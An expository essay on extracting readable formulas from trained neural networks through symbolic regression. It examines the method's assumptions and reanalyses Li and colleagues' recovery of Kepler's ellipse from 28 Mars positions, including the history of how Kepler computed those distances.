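# Explaining scientific data with a neural network and a symbolic surrogate: the two-stage approach and its assumptions

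## How the two stages work and what they assume

The two-stage approach uses a neural network to get a short formula from scientific data. In the first stage, a researcher trains the network on measurements until it predicts them well. In the second stage, a computer searches for a short formula whose outputs match the network's, and the researcher offers that formula as the explanation. Li, Ji and Zhang (2022), in *From Kepler to Newton*, set out the method in this form and tried it on four-hundred-year-old observations of Mars. They call the network a black-box model, meaning a predictor whose parameters do not show what rule it follows. The formula is a white-box model, which a person can read and check directly. It is also a surrogate, meaning a simpler model fitted to another model's outputs and used in its place.

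The two-stage approach is appealing because neural networks can fit almost any data but are hard to interpret, and readable formulas are hard to find. However, the formula is derived from the network, so it describes nature only indirectly. It might match the network's outputs without showing how the network works, and it might do both without explaining the phenomenon. Claims that the formula matches the network, shows how it works, or explains the phenomenon therefore each need their own evidence.

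### The neural network as a fitted function

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. For example, in a network that turns one number x into another, the first layer might multiply x by 100 different weights, add a constant to each product, and apply a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function, to each result. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The second layer takes weighted sums of those 100 results, adds a constant to each, and applies the activation function again. A final weighted sum gives the output. Kim, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Integration of Neural Network-Based Symbolic Regression in Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery*, write each layer as hᵢ = φ(Wᵢhᵢ₋₁), where h₀ is the input, Wᵢ is the layer's table of weights and φ is the activation function.

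With two such layers of 100 units, the network has 10,401 adjustable numbers. Anyone can print out the whole function, so the network is a black box only in the sense that a reader can learn very little from so many nested constants.

Training sets those constants. The program starts from random values, compares the network's outputs with the measured values, nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this thousands of times. The usual error is the mean squared error, or MSE. For n measurements yᵢ taken at inputs xᵢ, with N(xᵢ) for the network's outputs,

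MSE = (1/n) · Σ (yᵢ − N(xᵢ))².

Its square root, the RMSE, has the same units as y and is easier to picture.

A low error on the training data is easy to achieve, because a network with 10,401 constants can pass through 25 points however they were generated. Researchers therefore hold back some of the measurements, called the validation set, and compute the same error there. If the training error is tiny and the validation error is large, the network has fitted the peculiarities of its training points, which is called overfitting.

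A low validation error is evidence of accuracy only on inputs like the held-out ones. The network also produces outputs for inputs far from its data, and those outputs depend on how it is built. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it extrapolates linearly, as Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) note in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*. If it is trained on a single period of a sine wave, it will eventually continue in a straight line on either side. This is an example of inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to favor certain answers in cases that its data do not settle.

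### Symbolic regression

Ordinary regression finds the constants in a formula whose form has already been chosen, such as y = a + b·x. Symbolic regression also searches for the form. The user supplies building blocks, such as addition, multiplication and sine, and the program combines them into formulas, searching for ones that are accurate and short.

The program stores each candidate formula as an expression tree. In the tree for 2 + 3·sin(x), the plus sign is at the top, with the constant 2 and a multiplication sign below it. The constant 3 and the sine are below the multiplication sign, and x is below the sine. PySR, an open-source symbolic regression program, counts 1 for every operator, constant and variable by default, according to PySR's *Features and Options*, so this formula's six nodes give it a complexity of 6.

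Other people count complexity differently. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026), a software library that applies PySR to neural networks, counts a sine as 3 by default, which brings the same formula to 8. TuringBot, the program that Li and colleagues used, counts a division as 2 and a cosine as 4. The measure of simplicity is a convention, and the choice has some influence on which formulas look simple.

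PySR searches for formulas with a genetic algorithm. It starts with several separate populations of formulas, by default 31 populations of 27 formulas each, according to PySR's *API Reference*. It draws some formulas at random from one population, compares their fitness (a mix of accuracy and shortness), and usually picks the fittest. It then mutates a copy of that formula, for example by changing a plus sign to a multiplication sign, adjusting a constant, or adding or deleting a node in the formula's tree. Occasionally it does a crossover instead, in which two formulas swap branches of their trees. Whether a changed formula stays in the population depends partly on its fitness and partly on chance.

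After a round of such tournaments, according to Tan and colleagues, the program may simplify the formulas (x + x + x becomes 3·x) and tune their constants numerically, and some formulas migrate to other populations. In PySR, even a short run of 40 iterations involves hundreds of thousands of mutations and evaluations.

TuringBot uses simulated annealing, which repeatedly makes random changes to a candidate formula. It keeps changes that improve the formula and sometimes keeps one that makes it worse, though this becomes less likely as the run goes on. Accepting worse formulas early on helps the search escape local optima.

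Neither method is guaranteed to find the best formula. Symbolic regression is NP-hard, meaning no known fast method solves every case, so the programs rely on heuristics. A formula may be missing from the results because it fits badly or because the search never tried it.

What comes out is a list of formulas. Suppose the true relation is y = 2 + 3·sin(x), and someone measures it over one full period with a little noise (variance 0.01). A search could turn up the following candidates, where the last column is a score that the text below explains:

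| Formula | Complexity | MSE | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4.51 | none |
| 5.14 − x | 3 | 1.80 | 0.46 |
| 2 + sin(x) | 4 | 2.01 | off the front |
| 4.86 − 0.91·x | 5 | 1.77 | 0.01 |
| 2 + 3·sin(x) | 6 | 0.0100 | 5.18 |
| a longer formula that fits some of the noise | 12 | 0.0095 | 0.01 |

The Pareto front is the list of formulas for which no other formula found is both at least as short and more accurate. Here 2 + sin(x) drops out because 5.14 − x is shorter and has a lower error. The front depends only on error and length, so it doesn't matter that 2 + sin(x) is much closer in form to the truth.

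Somebody still has to choose one formula from the front. PySR's score measures how much accuracy each extra node buys. For two neighbours on the front with losses ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ (the loss is normally the MSE) and complexities c₁ and c₂, the longer formula gets

score = −(ln ℓ₂ − ln ℓ₁) / (c₂ − c₁).

Because the comparison uses the logarithm of the error, a tenfold drop counts the same whether the error was large or already small. Replacing 4.86 − 0.91·x with 2 + 3·sin(x) adds one node and cuts the error by a factor of 177, so the natural logarithm of the error falls by 5.18. The twelve-node formula has six more nodes and reduces the error by another 5 percent.

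Before comparing scores, PySR's default rule discards every formula whose loss is more than 1.5 times the lowest loss on the list. It then picks the formula with the highest score among the rest. In the example, the cut-off is about 0.014, which leaves two formulas, and the rule picks the right one. Li and colleagues looked for the same kind of jump on a plot of formula size against the negative logarithm of the error.

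### The two-stage procedure and the direct one

From here on, f is the true relation in nature, N is the trained network, and s is the formula. The two-stage procedure then goes like this:

1. Gather measured pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each y is f(x) plus some measurement error.
2. Set a few pairs aside for validation and train N on the others until the error is low on both parts.
3. Choose new inputs z₁, …, zₘ, often far more than n of them, and compute the outputs N(z₁), …, N(zₘ).
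4. Run symbolic regression on the generated pairs, which gives a Pareto front.
5. Select one formula s from the front, by a score or by judgement.
6. Interpret s: match its constants with physical quantities, see whether its form is a familiar one, and offer it as the explanation.

Researchers in this field call step 3 data augmentation. The generated pairs can be added to the measurements or, as in the steps above, replace them.

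The one-stage alternative skips steps 2 and 3 and runs symbolic regression directly on the measured pairs. Kim and colleagues take another one-stage route, training a network whose activation functions are operations such as sine, squaring and multiplication. A penalty during training drives most of the weights to zero, and the remaining network can be read as an equation. Neither approach produces a second model to compare the formula with.

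Fitting a neural network before the symbolic surrogate is useful because the network can smooth out noise and supply values at points where nobody measured. Researchers can also differentiate the network to get rates of change that are not in the data.

Training a network first can also help when there are many inputs, because the computing time of a genetic search grows exponentially with their number. Cranmer and colleagues give the example of a quantity that depends on 100 time steps with five values each, through an inner function applied at every step and an outer function applied to the sum of the results. If each function has a billion candidate formulas, a direct search has to consider a billion times a billion combinations. If a network has already learned the two functions in separate parts, one can fit a formula to each part, which leaves only two billion candidates. The saving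 depends on this separation, because a search that treats the network as a single box has as many inputs as a search on the raw data.

### From decision trees to general tools

The idea of fitting a readable model to a trained network predates its use with formulas. In 1994, Craven and Shavlik's *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* recast rule extraction as a learning problem in which the network can label as many examples as the learner needs. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presents their next program, TREPAN, which builds a decision tree this way. It generates artificial inputs, records how the network classifies them, and grows a tree that reproduces the classifications. Craven and Shavlik distinguished two measures that should still be kept separate: accuracy, the share of test cases the tree classified correctly,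 and fidelity, the share on which it agreed with the network.

On heart disease data, the network was right in 84.5 percent of test cases and the extracted tree in 81.8 percent. Two standard programs that learned trees directly from the data reached 71.0 and 74.6 percent. The extracted trees were also more accurate than the directly learned trees in the other three domains, although the difference was not statistically significant for DNA promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins).

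This is decent evidence that training a network first can help, but the benefit may not carry over to formulas. A decision tree splits its data at every branch and runs short of examples near the bottom, where a network can help by labeling new ones. A formula with four constants is fitted to all the data at once, so it needs extra examples much less.

A surrogate can be right when it disagrees with its network, as the promoter results show. The tree there was right in 87.6 percent of test cases but agreed with the network in only 85.7 percent. Since the network was right in 90.6 percent and there are only two classes, the tree must have been right and the network wrong in nearly 6 percent of all test cases, which is more than half of the network's mistakes.

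Formulas replaced trees as surrogates around 2019. In *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels*, Alaa and van der Schaar described a symbolic "model of a model" that turns a black box into a white-box function. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) used symbolic regression to extract physical laws from networks trained on moving bodies, and Cranmer and colleagues extended that work in 2020. Li and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2021, developed a general method for science that pairs a black box for prediction with a white box for explanation.

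By 2026 there were general tools such as SymTorch, which can wrap any part of a network written in PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks. SymTorch records that part's inputs and outputs and passes them to PySR. Fitting formulas to the inputs and outputs of a trained network, or of one of its parts, is called symbolic distillation. Tan and colleagues still consider it underexplored.

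### Three gaps

With three functions in play there are three ways to be off. N − f is the network's error about the phenomenon. s − N is the formula's departure from the network, and the smaller it is, the higher the formula's fidelity. s − f is the formula's own error about the phenomenon, and it is the one that a scientist cares about in the end. At any input x the third gap is the sum of the first two, which gives the triangle inequality:

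|s(x) − f(x)| ≤ |s(x) − N(x)| + |N(x) − f(x)|.

The same inequality holds for the RMSE over any fixed set of inputs. If the network has an RMSE of 0.03 and the RMSE between the formula and the network is 0.04, the formula's own RMSE is at most 0.07. The inequality does not hold for the MSE, which papers often report. In this example, the two MSEs are 0.0009 and 0.0016, which add up to 0.0025, but the formula's own MSE could be as high as 0.0049.

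Adding the two errors gives a bound only if both are measured on the same fixed set of inputs. The validation error comes from a few held-back measurements, while the error of the formula against the network comes from generated inputs that may lie elsewhere. Nobody observes f directly, so the validation error compares N with measurements that contain errors of their own.

The inequality is mainly useful for showing that a small s − N cannot make up for a large N − f. The errors that Li and colleagues list for their candidate formulas measure the gap between formula and network, so they do not establish the size of s − f on their own. One can check s directly by comparing its values with measurements not used in the training or the selection.

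The bound is also only an upper limit. With gaps of 0.03 and 0.04, the formula could be off by as little as 0.01 if the two errors mostly cancel. This can happen because a short formula cannot reproduce every small fluctuation in a network's output, and if those fluctuations come from noise, omitting them reduces the error. Cranmer and colleagues found that their extracted formulas did better than the network on out-of-distribution data, meaning inputs unlike those in training. A formula with perfect fidelity would have copied all of the network's mistakes.

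### Five assumptions

To get from measurements to an explanation by this route, one has to assume five things.

1. The network is accurate where the second stage samples it. In the notation above, N − f has to be small over the whole range of the generated inputs. The validation error is evidence about this only near the validation points, and if there are just a handful of them the estimate is rough.

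2. The generated points do not mislead. A thousand outputs from a network trained on thirty measurements do not contain a thirty-first measurement. They contain the thirty, plus the network's inductive bias, and they look cleaner than real data because the scatter is gone. An error can be small everywhere and still have a pattern, like the corners of a ReLU network, and a search that may use long formulas will start to fit the pattern. A different network might also have generated different points. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, stress that for many prediction tasks several models reach nearly the same accuracy while they rely on different features or structures. Training a few networks from different random starts and comparing the formulas would be a cheap test.

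3. The right formula is expressible and gets selected. If the user leaves out the cosine, or the law needs more than the 30 nodes that PySR allows by default, the search cannot reach it. There may not even be a short formula in the quantities that somebody happened to measure. Tan and colleagues call the belief that there is one "an assumption that frequently fails in practice". And the right formula can sit on the Pareto front while the selection rule prefers its neighbour, as happened to the expected equation in some of their own tests.

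4. The formula matches the network beyond the sampled points. Fitting s to N at a thousand inputs checks the match at those inputs, and makes it plausible in between if both functions are smooth. Further out there is no such reason. A sine keeps oscillating and a ReLU network goes off in a straight line, so the two must part eventually. If the aim is to predict nature, this could be good news, because the formula may be the one that is right. If the aim is to describe the network, the description is wrong out there.

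5. A match in outputs licenses claims about the network or about nature. One program can add up the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, and another can compute n(n + 1)/2. Their outputs are identical for every n, and someone who inferred the workings of the first from the formula in the second would be mistaken. The same goes for nature, since a formula for the shape of an orbit leaves open what makes the planet move that way. Li and colleagues accept this and leave it to human experts to give the variables their meaning. Vidal and Ferry warn more generally that after-the-fact explanations of a model can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation. Shrinking s − N does not help with any of this, because two mechanisms can differ when that gap is exactly zero.

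## Worked example: the orbit of Mars from 28 positions

Li and colleagues first tried the two-stage approach on the orbit of Mars. They wanted to see whether a computer could get from the records of Johannes Kepler's time to his first law, the rule that a planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. They therefore used no modern measurements. Their data are 28 positions of Mars from 1582 to 1595, which they copied from *Astronomia Nova*, the book of 1609 in which Kepler presented the law. Kepler had worked mostly from the observations of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, who had no telescope but measured more accurately than anyone before him. Here are six of the 28 rows:

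| Date (old calendar) | Longitude of Mars, seen from the Sun | Distance from the Sun (AU) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 December 1582 | 106.12° | 1.62104 | +3′49″ |
| 30 December 1582 | 107.94° | 1.62443 | +5′50″ |
| 4 February 1585 | 143.56° | 1.66400 | −3′08″ |
| 28 June 1591 | 278.49° | 1.42608 | −5′39″ |
| 22 August 1593 | 340.26° | 1.38463 | −0′36″ |
| 18 December 1595 | 73.04° | 1.54539 | −0′59″ |

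One astronomical unit (AU) is the average distance between the Earth and the Sun. Nobody in Kepler's time knew it in miles, so Kepler called it 100,000 and gave the other distances in proportion. The last column gives the difference between the direction of Mars from the Earth that Kepler calculated and the one that Tycho observed, in minutes and seconds of arc (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree). Every difference is less than six minutes. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the data were as accurate as the period could offer.

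The network had three layers and a width of 100, and it predicted the distance r from the longitude θ. It trained on 25 of the rows for 200,000 epochs, or passes through the data, and the other three rows served for validation. The final mean squared error was 4 × 10⁻¹¹ on the training rows and 7 × 10⁻⁸ on the validation rows. Taking square roots gives typical errors of 0.000006 AU and 0.00026 AU. The network thus reproduced the training rows to about the last digit that Kepler printed. Its typical error on the validation rows was about forty times larger, but still only about a thousandth of the range over which the distance varies.

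Li and colleagues then fed the network 1,000 random longitudes and recorded its outputs. The formula search used these 1,000 points and none of the 28 rows, though this does not show that the search needed the network.

### Fifteen formulas and one ellipse

The search program, TuringBot, could combine numbers and θ by addition, multiplication, division and the cosine. (One of its longer results also contains a sine, so it must have had that too.) It returned fifteen formulas, including these:

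| Size | Error against the network (AU) | Formula for r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.088419 | 1.54806 |
| 7 | 0.045791 | 1.45537 + 0.021878·θ² |
| 8 | 0.038594 | 1.53256 − 0.101048·cos θ |
| 11 | 0.004519 | 1.51578 − 0.142019·cos(θ + 0.542453) |
| 13 | 0.003003 | 1.51836 − 0.141285·cos(0.979081·(−0.544189 − θ)) |
| 14 | 0.000136 | 1.51977 / (1.00625 + 0.0932972·cos(θ + 0.544536)) |
| 16 | 0.000133 | 1.51975 / (1.00625 + 0.0933058·cos(1.00017·θ + 0.544619)) |

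Here θ is in radians and runs from −π to π. In the fourteen-unit formula, the four constants count for 4 units, θ for 1, the division for 2, the cosine for 4, and the two additions and the multiplication for 3.

Li and colleagues chose this formula because the error drops most sharply at its size. Going from size 13 to size 14 cuts the error by a factor of 22, while adding two more units of size reduces it by about 2 percent. The longest formula on the list, at size 29, has an error of 0.00003 AU, but its nested fractions are hard to read.

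Expanding the fraction explains the big drop in error. For small x, 1/(1 + x) is roughly 1 − x + x². The formula of size 11 has the constant and the x term but lacks the x² term, which varies between 0 and 0.013 AU in the Mars orbit. The constant can absorb the average of that term, which leaves a variation of 0.0065 AU either way and a root mean square error of about 0.0046 AU, close to the error in the table. Division adds three units of size and supplies the x² term and all the smaller terms after it.

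The rest is school algebra. Dividing the top and bottom of the chosen formula by 1.00625 gives

r = 1.51033 / (1 + 0.0927177·cos(θ + 0.544536)).

An ellipse has the equation r = l / (1 + ε·cos ν), where r is the distance from a focus. Here ν is the angle from perihelion (the point nearest the Sun), l is the distance when ν is 90 degrees, and ε is the eccentricity, which is 0 for a circle and close to 1 for a long, thin ellipse. The formula has this form, so it describes an ellipse with the Sun at a focus and an eccentricity of 0.0927. That is within 0.1 percent of Kepler's figure of 0.09264 and about 0.7 percent below the modern value of 0.0934.

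The constant 0.544536 puts the perihelion of Mars at a longitude of −31.2 degrees, or 328.8 degrees. The Earth passes that longitude in August. Li and colleagues compared this with the dates of the nine closest approaches of Mars to the Earth between 1561 and 2050. All nine fall in August, as they should if Mars is near its perihelion then.

The formula is short enough to check by hand against Kepler's rows, which is a better test than its error against the network. At 143.56 degrees, the angle inside the cosine is 143.56 + 31.20 = 174.76 degrees, and its cosine is −0.9958. The denominator is then 0.9077 and the distance is 1.6640 AU, where Kepler has 1.66400. At 340.26 degrees, the cosine is 0.9801, the denominator is 1.0909, and the distance is 1.3845 AU, against Kepler's 1.38463. Over all 28 rows, the root mean square error is about 0.00015 AU, and the largest error, in the first row,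 is 0.0004 AU.

### What people supplied

Before Li and colleagues' procedure began, people had made several choices that turned a hard problem into an easy one. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the procedure as "hypothesis-free", in contrast to Kepler, who proposed the ellipse and then tested it.

The researchers chose to give the network Mars's longitude and distance, both measured from the Sun, which Kepler had needed years of work to obtain. Tycho had observed Mars from the Earth, where its direction depends on the motion of both planets and it sometimes appears to move backward against the stars. Copernicus and Tycho had measured planetary motion from the center of the Earth's orbit, but Kepler insisted on the Sun itself. The choice of origin matters because the equation of an ellipse measured from its center instead of a focus contains a square root, which was not among the operations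 that the search could use.

Li and colleagues allowed the cosine because the plotted points looked periodic. Without it, the program would have had to approximate a periodic curve with fractions and powers of θ. One of the fifteen formulas does this with a fraction that has θ² in the denominator, and its error is 0.031 AU.

The program output the formula of size 14 as a string of symbols with a good score, but someone also had to recognize what it described. Li and colleagues knew the polar equation of an ellipse, rearranged the formula to match it, and named the constants.

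### Where the distances came from

Li and colleagues state that Kepler computed the longitudes in the table. They mistakenly credit the distances to triangulation, a method Kepler did use in *Astronomia Nova*. Mars takes 687 days to orbit the Sun, so it is at the same place in two sightings 687 days apart, while the Earth is at two different places. The two lines of sight cross at Mars, and trigonometry gives the distance.

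The table is in chapter 53, where Kepler triangulates differently. He uses an earlier model, his "vicarious hypothesis", to get the direction of Mars as seen from the Sun. According to Kepler's Discovery, a website about his work, the model was physically false but predicted directions well. That direction, the Earth's position and Tycho's sighting of Mars from the Earth determine a triangle, which gives Mars's distance from the Sun.

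The results could be very poor. For 26 and 30 December 1582, Kepler obtained distances of 1.63147 and 1.58907 AU. Mars was moving away from the Sun at the time, and he expected the second distance to be 0.00336 AU larger, but it was 0.0424 AU smaller. He explained that an error of one minute of arc, which an observer could easily make, would shift either distance by 0.01 AU. For pairs of dates further apart, the same error would shift a distance by only 0.0005 to 0.001 AU.

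In the table, the distances for the same two dates are 1.62104 and 1.62443 AU. The second is larger by 0.00339 AU, almost exactly as Kepler expected. He remarks beside the table that he has added the distances as if he already knew them, and that they are correct if they reproduce the observations. Three chapters later he explains that he had worked them out earlier with his rule of libration, a regular swing of the planet toward the Sun and back.

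Kepler found this rule partly through a numerical coincidence. He had established that a circular orbit was too wide at the sides and that an egg-shaped one was too narrow by about as much. The true orbit had to lie between them, so he needed to trim the circle by about 429 parts in 100,000. Then he happened to notice the number 100,429 in another calculation, where it was the distance of Mars from the Sun at the side of a circular orbit with a radius of 100,000. He wrote that he felt as if he had woken from sleep when he saw that replacing this distance with the radius would trim the circle by the right amount.

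In modern notation, let the average distance be 1 and let the Sun lie a distance e from the center of the orbit. The rule is then r = 1 + e·cos β, where β is an angle at the center, which Kepler counted from aphelion, the point farthest from the Sun. Holder (2011), in *Kepler's Differential Equations*, shows in a few lines that this is an ellipse with the Sun at a focus. If φ is the angle at the Sun, also from aphelion, the geometry gives r·cos φ = e + cos β. According to the rule, cos β = (r − 1)/e, and substituting this leaves

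r = (1 − e²) / (1 − e·cos φ).

Measuring the angle from perihelion changes the minus sign in the denominator to a plus. The result is the formula the search found, apart from the scale.

The constants match as well. Kepler settled on the dimensions of his orbit in chapter 54, and he gave the direction of the aphelion in chapter 53, for the end of the year 1600:

| Quantity | Kepler's value | Value from the formula |
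|---|---|---|
| Aphelion distance (AU) | 1.66465 | 1.66467 |
| Perihelion distance (AU) | 1.38234 | 1.38218 |
| Average of the two (AU) | 1.52350 | 1.52343 |
| Eccentricity | 0.09265 | 0.09272 |
| Direction of aphelion | 149.0° | 148.8° |

The gap in the last row arises because the aphelion of Mars drifts forward by about a minute of arc a year. In the middle of the period the table covers, it was about 0.2 degrees behind its place in 1600. A formula that contains only θ cannot represent this drift, which causes some of the small errors that remain. Rounding and simple mistakes probably cause others. *From the Epicycles of the Greeks to Kepler's Ellipse* (Boccaletti, 2001) quotes the historian Otto Neugebauer, who thought the number of trivial computing errors in Kepler's publications "enormous".

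The two stages therefore recovered the model that produced the numbers. This is a fair test of the method, and researchers often run similar tests on data computed from a known formula. The method passed despite the small irregularities. But the experiment does not show that a network and a formula search could have found the ellipse in Tycho's observations, because the distances had already been computed from an ellipse.

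It also changes how to interpret the agreement on the eccentricity. The data Li and colleagues used already contained Kepler's value, whereas they explain that their result is closer to his than to the modern one because they used the same data as he did. Kepler had reached his value by compromise. His estimates ranged from about 0.0923 to 0.0930, and he spoke of deciding such matters by counting votes. He warned that even the most exact observations could not determine the relative size of the orbits to within 100 of his units, or 0.001 AU. The formula fits the 28 rows about seven times more closely than that, which alone suggests that the distances were not measurements.

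The evidence for the ellipse from Tycho's observations is in the last column of the table. Kepler assumed the distances, calculated where Mars should appear from the Earth, and came within six minutes of arc of what Tycho saw. This is a legitimate test of a hypothesis, but neither the network nor the formula search used this column.

The experiment could be repeated on data that depend less on the ellipse, starting with the distances in chapter 51, which Kepler derived from observations. He later compared them with the libration rule. For one pair of matching points on the two sides of the orbit, the observations gave 1.54400 and 1.54278 AU and the rule gave 1.54338. The largest disagreements between the observations and the rule are about 0.002 AU. With errors of that size and only a dozen or so distances, finding the right formula would be much harder. The search might still select the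 ellipse over the formula of size 11, which is off by 0.0045 AU on average, but this would need to be tested.

### Donahue's charge and the replies

Historians have argued about how Kepler made his tables since 1988, when William Donahue, who later translated *Astronomia Nova* into English, published "Kepler's fabricated figures: Covering up the mess in the New astronomy" in the *Journal for the History of Astronomy*. In a passage quoted on the website Kepler's Discovery, Donahue says that triangulation was too imprecise for Kepler to have found the orbit with it, and served him only as a guide. This contradicts popular accounts, in which Kepler plots triangulated points and notices that they lie on an ellipse. According to the same website, Kepler generated a table of planetary positions from the elliptical model and tried to make it look as if he had triangulated them.

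That description gives no chapter number, but it fits the table in chapter 53. An editor of Kepler's collected works wrote a detailed reply to Donahue in German, *Kepler's complicated way to truth*, and its notes cite the page of this table right next to Donahue's article. Donahue therefore very likely meant this table, though the citation does not prove it. Which table he meant makes little difference to the Mars experiment, since Kepler's own remark in chapter 56 settles where the distances came from.

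Whether Kepler deceived anyone is a separate question. The *New York Times* ran the story in January 1990 under a headline about fabricated data. A mathematician who reviewed the German reply agreed with it, arguing that Kepler was profoundly religious and regarded lying as a sin. This is weak evidence about a table of numbers. Kepler's text is better evidence, but it supports both readings. He states openly that the distances came from the libration rule. But he also writes in chapter 53 that anyone who applies the chapter's method to these observations will get these same distances, and his own worked examples give slightly different values. For the first and fourth dates he gets 1.58792 and 1.64364 AU, while the table has 1.58852 and 1.64421.

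In *The Composition of Kepler's Astronomia nova*, Voelkel (2001) accepts Donahue's finding that *Astronomia nova* is not a true history of Kepler's research, and adds that Kepler never claimed it was. Voelkel thinks Kepler arranged the story to persuade hostile readers. Astronomers of the time thought physical causes did not belong in the mathematics of planetary orbits, and Tycho's son-in-law had the right to censor any work that used Tycho's observations. Kepler therefore made it look as if he had turned to physics only after the traditional kind of model had failed.

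Historians also disagree about how strong Kepler's case for the ellipse was. Newton remarked some eighty years later that Kepler had only guessed it, according to *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014), a set of lecture notes from Tufts University. The lecturer defends Kepler, stressing that he demanded plausible physics before he went from an approximate orbit to an exact one. He had good reason to, because fit alone did not single out his theory. Voelkel describes how David Fabricius, a pastor and amateur astronomer, used uniform circular motions to build a model whose path seemed indistinguishable from Kepler's ellipse. Kepler still preferred his own theory because he thought it gave the physical cause of the motion, whereas the formula search in the Mars experiment compared formulas only on accuracy and length.

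## What the network's generated data can and cannot add

The 1,000 points that the network generated, which were used to find the Mars formula, added no observations of Mars. Anyone with the training program, its random seed and the 25 rows on which Li and colleagues trained their network could compute the same points.

Information theory has a precise form of this argument. Let D be the measurements and G the generated pairs. The training program computes the network N from D and from choices that people made, such as the number of layers and the random seed. N then determines G. If those choices do not depend on the true relation f, the data processing inequality applies:

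I(f; G) ≤ I(f; D).

Here I(f; D) is the mutual information, which measures how much D narrows down what f could be. Processing the data can reduce this information but not increase it.

The generated points can still be useful. Processing can make information easier to access, just as sorting a list of names makes it easier to search. People's choices in designing the network can also add knowledge. A network that favors smooth curves will fill the gaps between measurements sensibly if the true relation is smooth there, and its outputs may then be closer to the truth than the measurements are. In that case, the network has added an assumption of smoothness, its inductive bias, which generating more points does not test.

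### A smooth error and a hundred thousand points

Suppose the true relation is f(x) = 3x for x between 0 and 1. Someone takes 25 evenly spaced measurements with a typical error of 0.2 and trains a network on them, and the network comes out slightly too high in the middle:

N(x) = 3x + 0.1·sin(πx).

Its root mean square error is 0.07, which is respectable given the errors in the measurements. The researcher now generates evenly spaced points from N and fits a formula of the right form, s(x) = b·x, by least squares:

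| Generated points | Fitted slope b | Textbook error bar | Distance from the true slope, in error bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.096 | 0.025 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 3.0955 | 0.0024 | 39 |
| 100,000 | 3.0955 | 0.00024 | 394 |

As the researcher generates more points, the fitted slope settles at 3 + 0.3/π, the best slope for the network's curve, rather than at the true slope of 3. The error bar keeps shrinking because the textbook formula treats every generated point as an independent observation. With 1,000 points, the researcher would rule out the true slope with great confidence.

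A direct fit to the 25 measurements would give the slope an error bar of about 0.07, and 3.0955 is only 1.4 error bars from the true value. To get a reasonable error bar for the network route, one would have to repeatedly resample the measurements, retrain the network, generate new points and refit the formula, then see how much the slope varies.

Allowing the search to use longer formulas makes the problem worse. The search can then find 3x + 0.1·sin(πx), which reduces the error against the network from 0.044 to zero but raises the error against nature from 0.055 to 0.071. In the original measurements, the bump in the middle is about as large as its error bar, so a careful person would ignore it. The generated data has no scatter to hide the bump, and a rule that picks formulas by sharp drops in error will select the one that includes it.

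In *Recovery-Directed Symbolic Distillation of Neural Likelihoods*, Fernandez and Li (2026) make the same criticism of an earlier method that fits formulas to a smoothed estimate of a probability distribution. They note that the resulting formula inherits the estimate's error.

Similarly, the longest formulas in the Mars list, sizes 21 to 29, match the network to between 0.00003 and 0.00006 AU, but the network's typical error on the three validation rows was 0.00026 AU. These formulas therefore match the network several times more closely than the network matches the rows it was not trained on.

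The error bars matter for Mars too. Li and colleagues give the eccentricity as 0.0927177, without an error bar. Treating the 1,000 generated points as independent would give an error bar of roughly 0.000004, which would put Kepler's value of 0.09264 nearly 20 error bars away. A fit to the 28 rows would have an error bar of roughly 0.00003, which would put Kepler's value about 3 error bars away. Even this larger error bar assumes that the small errors in Kepler's table are independent.

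### The ellipse from three rows

Finding the constants of the Mars ellipse takes very little data. If the perihelion is at longitude ϖ, the ellipse is r = l / (1 + ε·cos(θ − ϖ)). Taking the reciprocal of both sides and expanding the cosine gives

1/r = A + B·cos θ + C·sin θ,

where A = 1/l, B = (ε/l)·cos ϖ and C = (ε/l)·sin ϖ. This equation is linear in A, B and C, so three rows of the table are enough to find them:

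| Longitude θ | Distance r (AU) | 1/r | cos θ | sin θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 143.56139° | 1.66400 | 0.60096 | −0.80449 | 0.59396 |
| 252.12722° | 1.47891 | 0.67617 | −0.30690 | −0.95174 |
| 340.25694° | 1.38463 | 0.72221 | 0.94122 | −0.33780 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two removes A and leaves two equations for B and C. The solution is A = 0.66207, B = 0.05251 and C = −0.03176. The eccentricity is √(B² + C²)/A = 0.0927, and the perihelion is at −31.2 degrees. Both agree with the values that Li and colleagues got from a network, 1,000 generated points and a formula search.

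Tested on the other 25 rows, the three-row ellipse has a root-mean-square error of 0.00016 AU and a largest error of 0.0004 AU. The formula from the two-stage procedure does about equally well, with a root-mean-square error of 0.00015 AU. The ellipse does this well partly because the three rows are spread around the orbit. Three neighboring rows would determine it much less accurately.

This comparison is unfair in one important way, because it presupposes the ellipse. The formula search had to find the form of the equation, but nobody would write an equation for 1/r with exactly these three terms without already knowing the answer. The calculation shows only that the network was not needed to find the constants.

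Running the same formula search directly on the 28 rows would test whether the network was needed to find the formula's form, but Li and colleagues report no such run. The direct search would probably have worked. The network passes almost exactly through the 25 training rows, so a formula's error against the rows should be close to its error against the network. The error would then drop nearly as sharply when a direct search reached the ellipse. The test would take little computation, and without it the Mars experiment is no evidence that the first stage helped.

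### Smoothing and rates of change

The network is more clearly useful in other problems, such as smoothing noisy data. If the network's fitted curve cannot bend sharply, it passes between neighboring measurements instead of through each one. This amounts to averaging them, and averaging k independent errors reduces the typical error by a factor of √k. However, smoothing also flattens sharp peaks.

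In *Explainable Hierarchical Deep Learning Neural Networks (Ex-HiDeNN)*, Batley, Park and colleagues (2025) list smoothing as one benefit of fitting a network first, because genetic searches tend to fit noise. This is plausible, but fitting a formula with three or four constants also averages over the noise, across the whole data set at once. Smoothing by a network should therefore matter most when a later step cannot tolerate noise.

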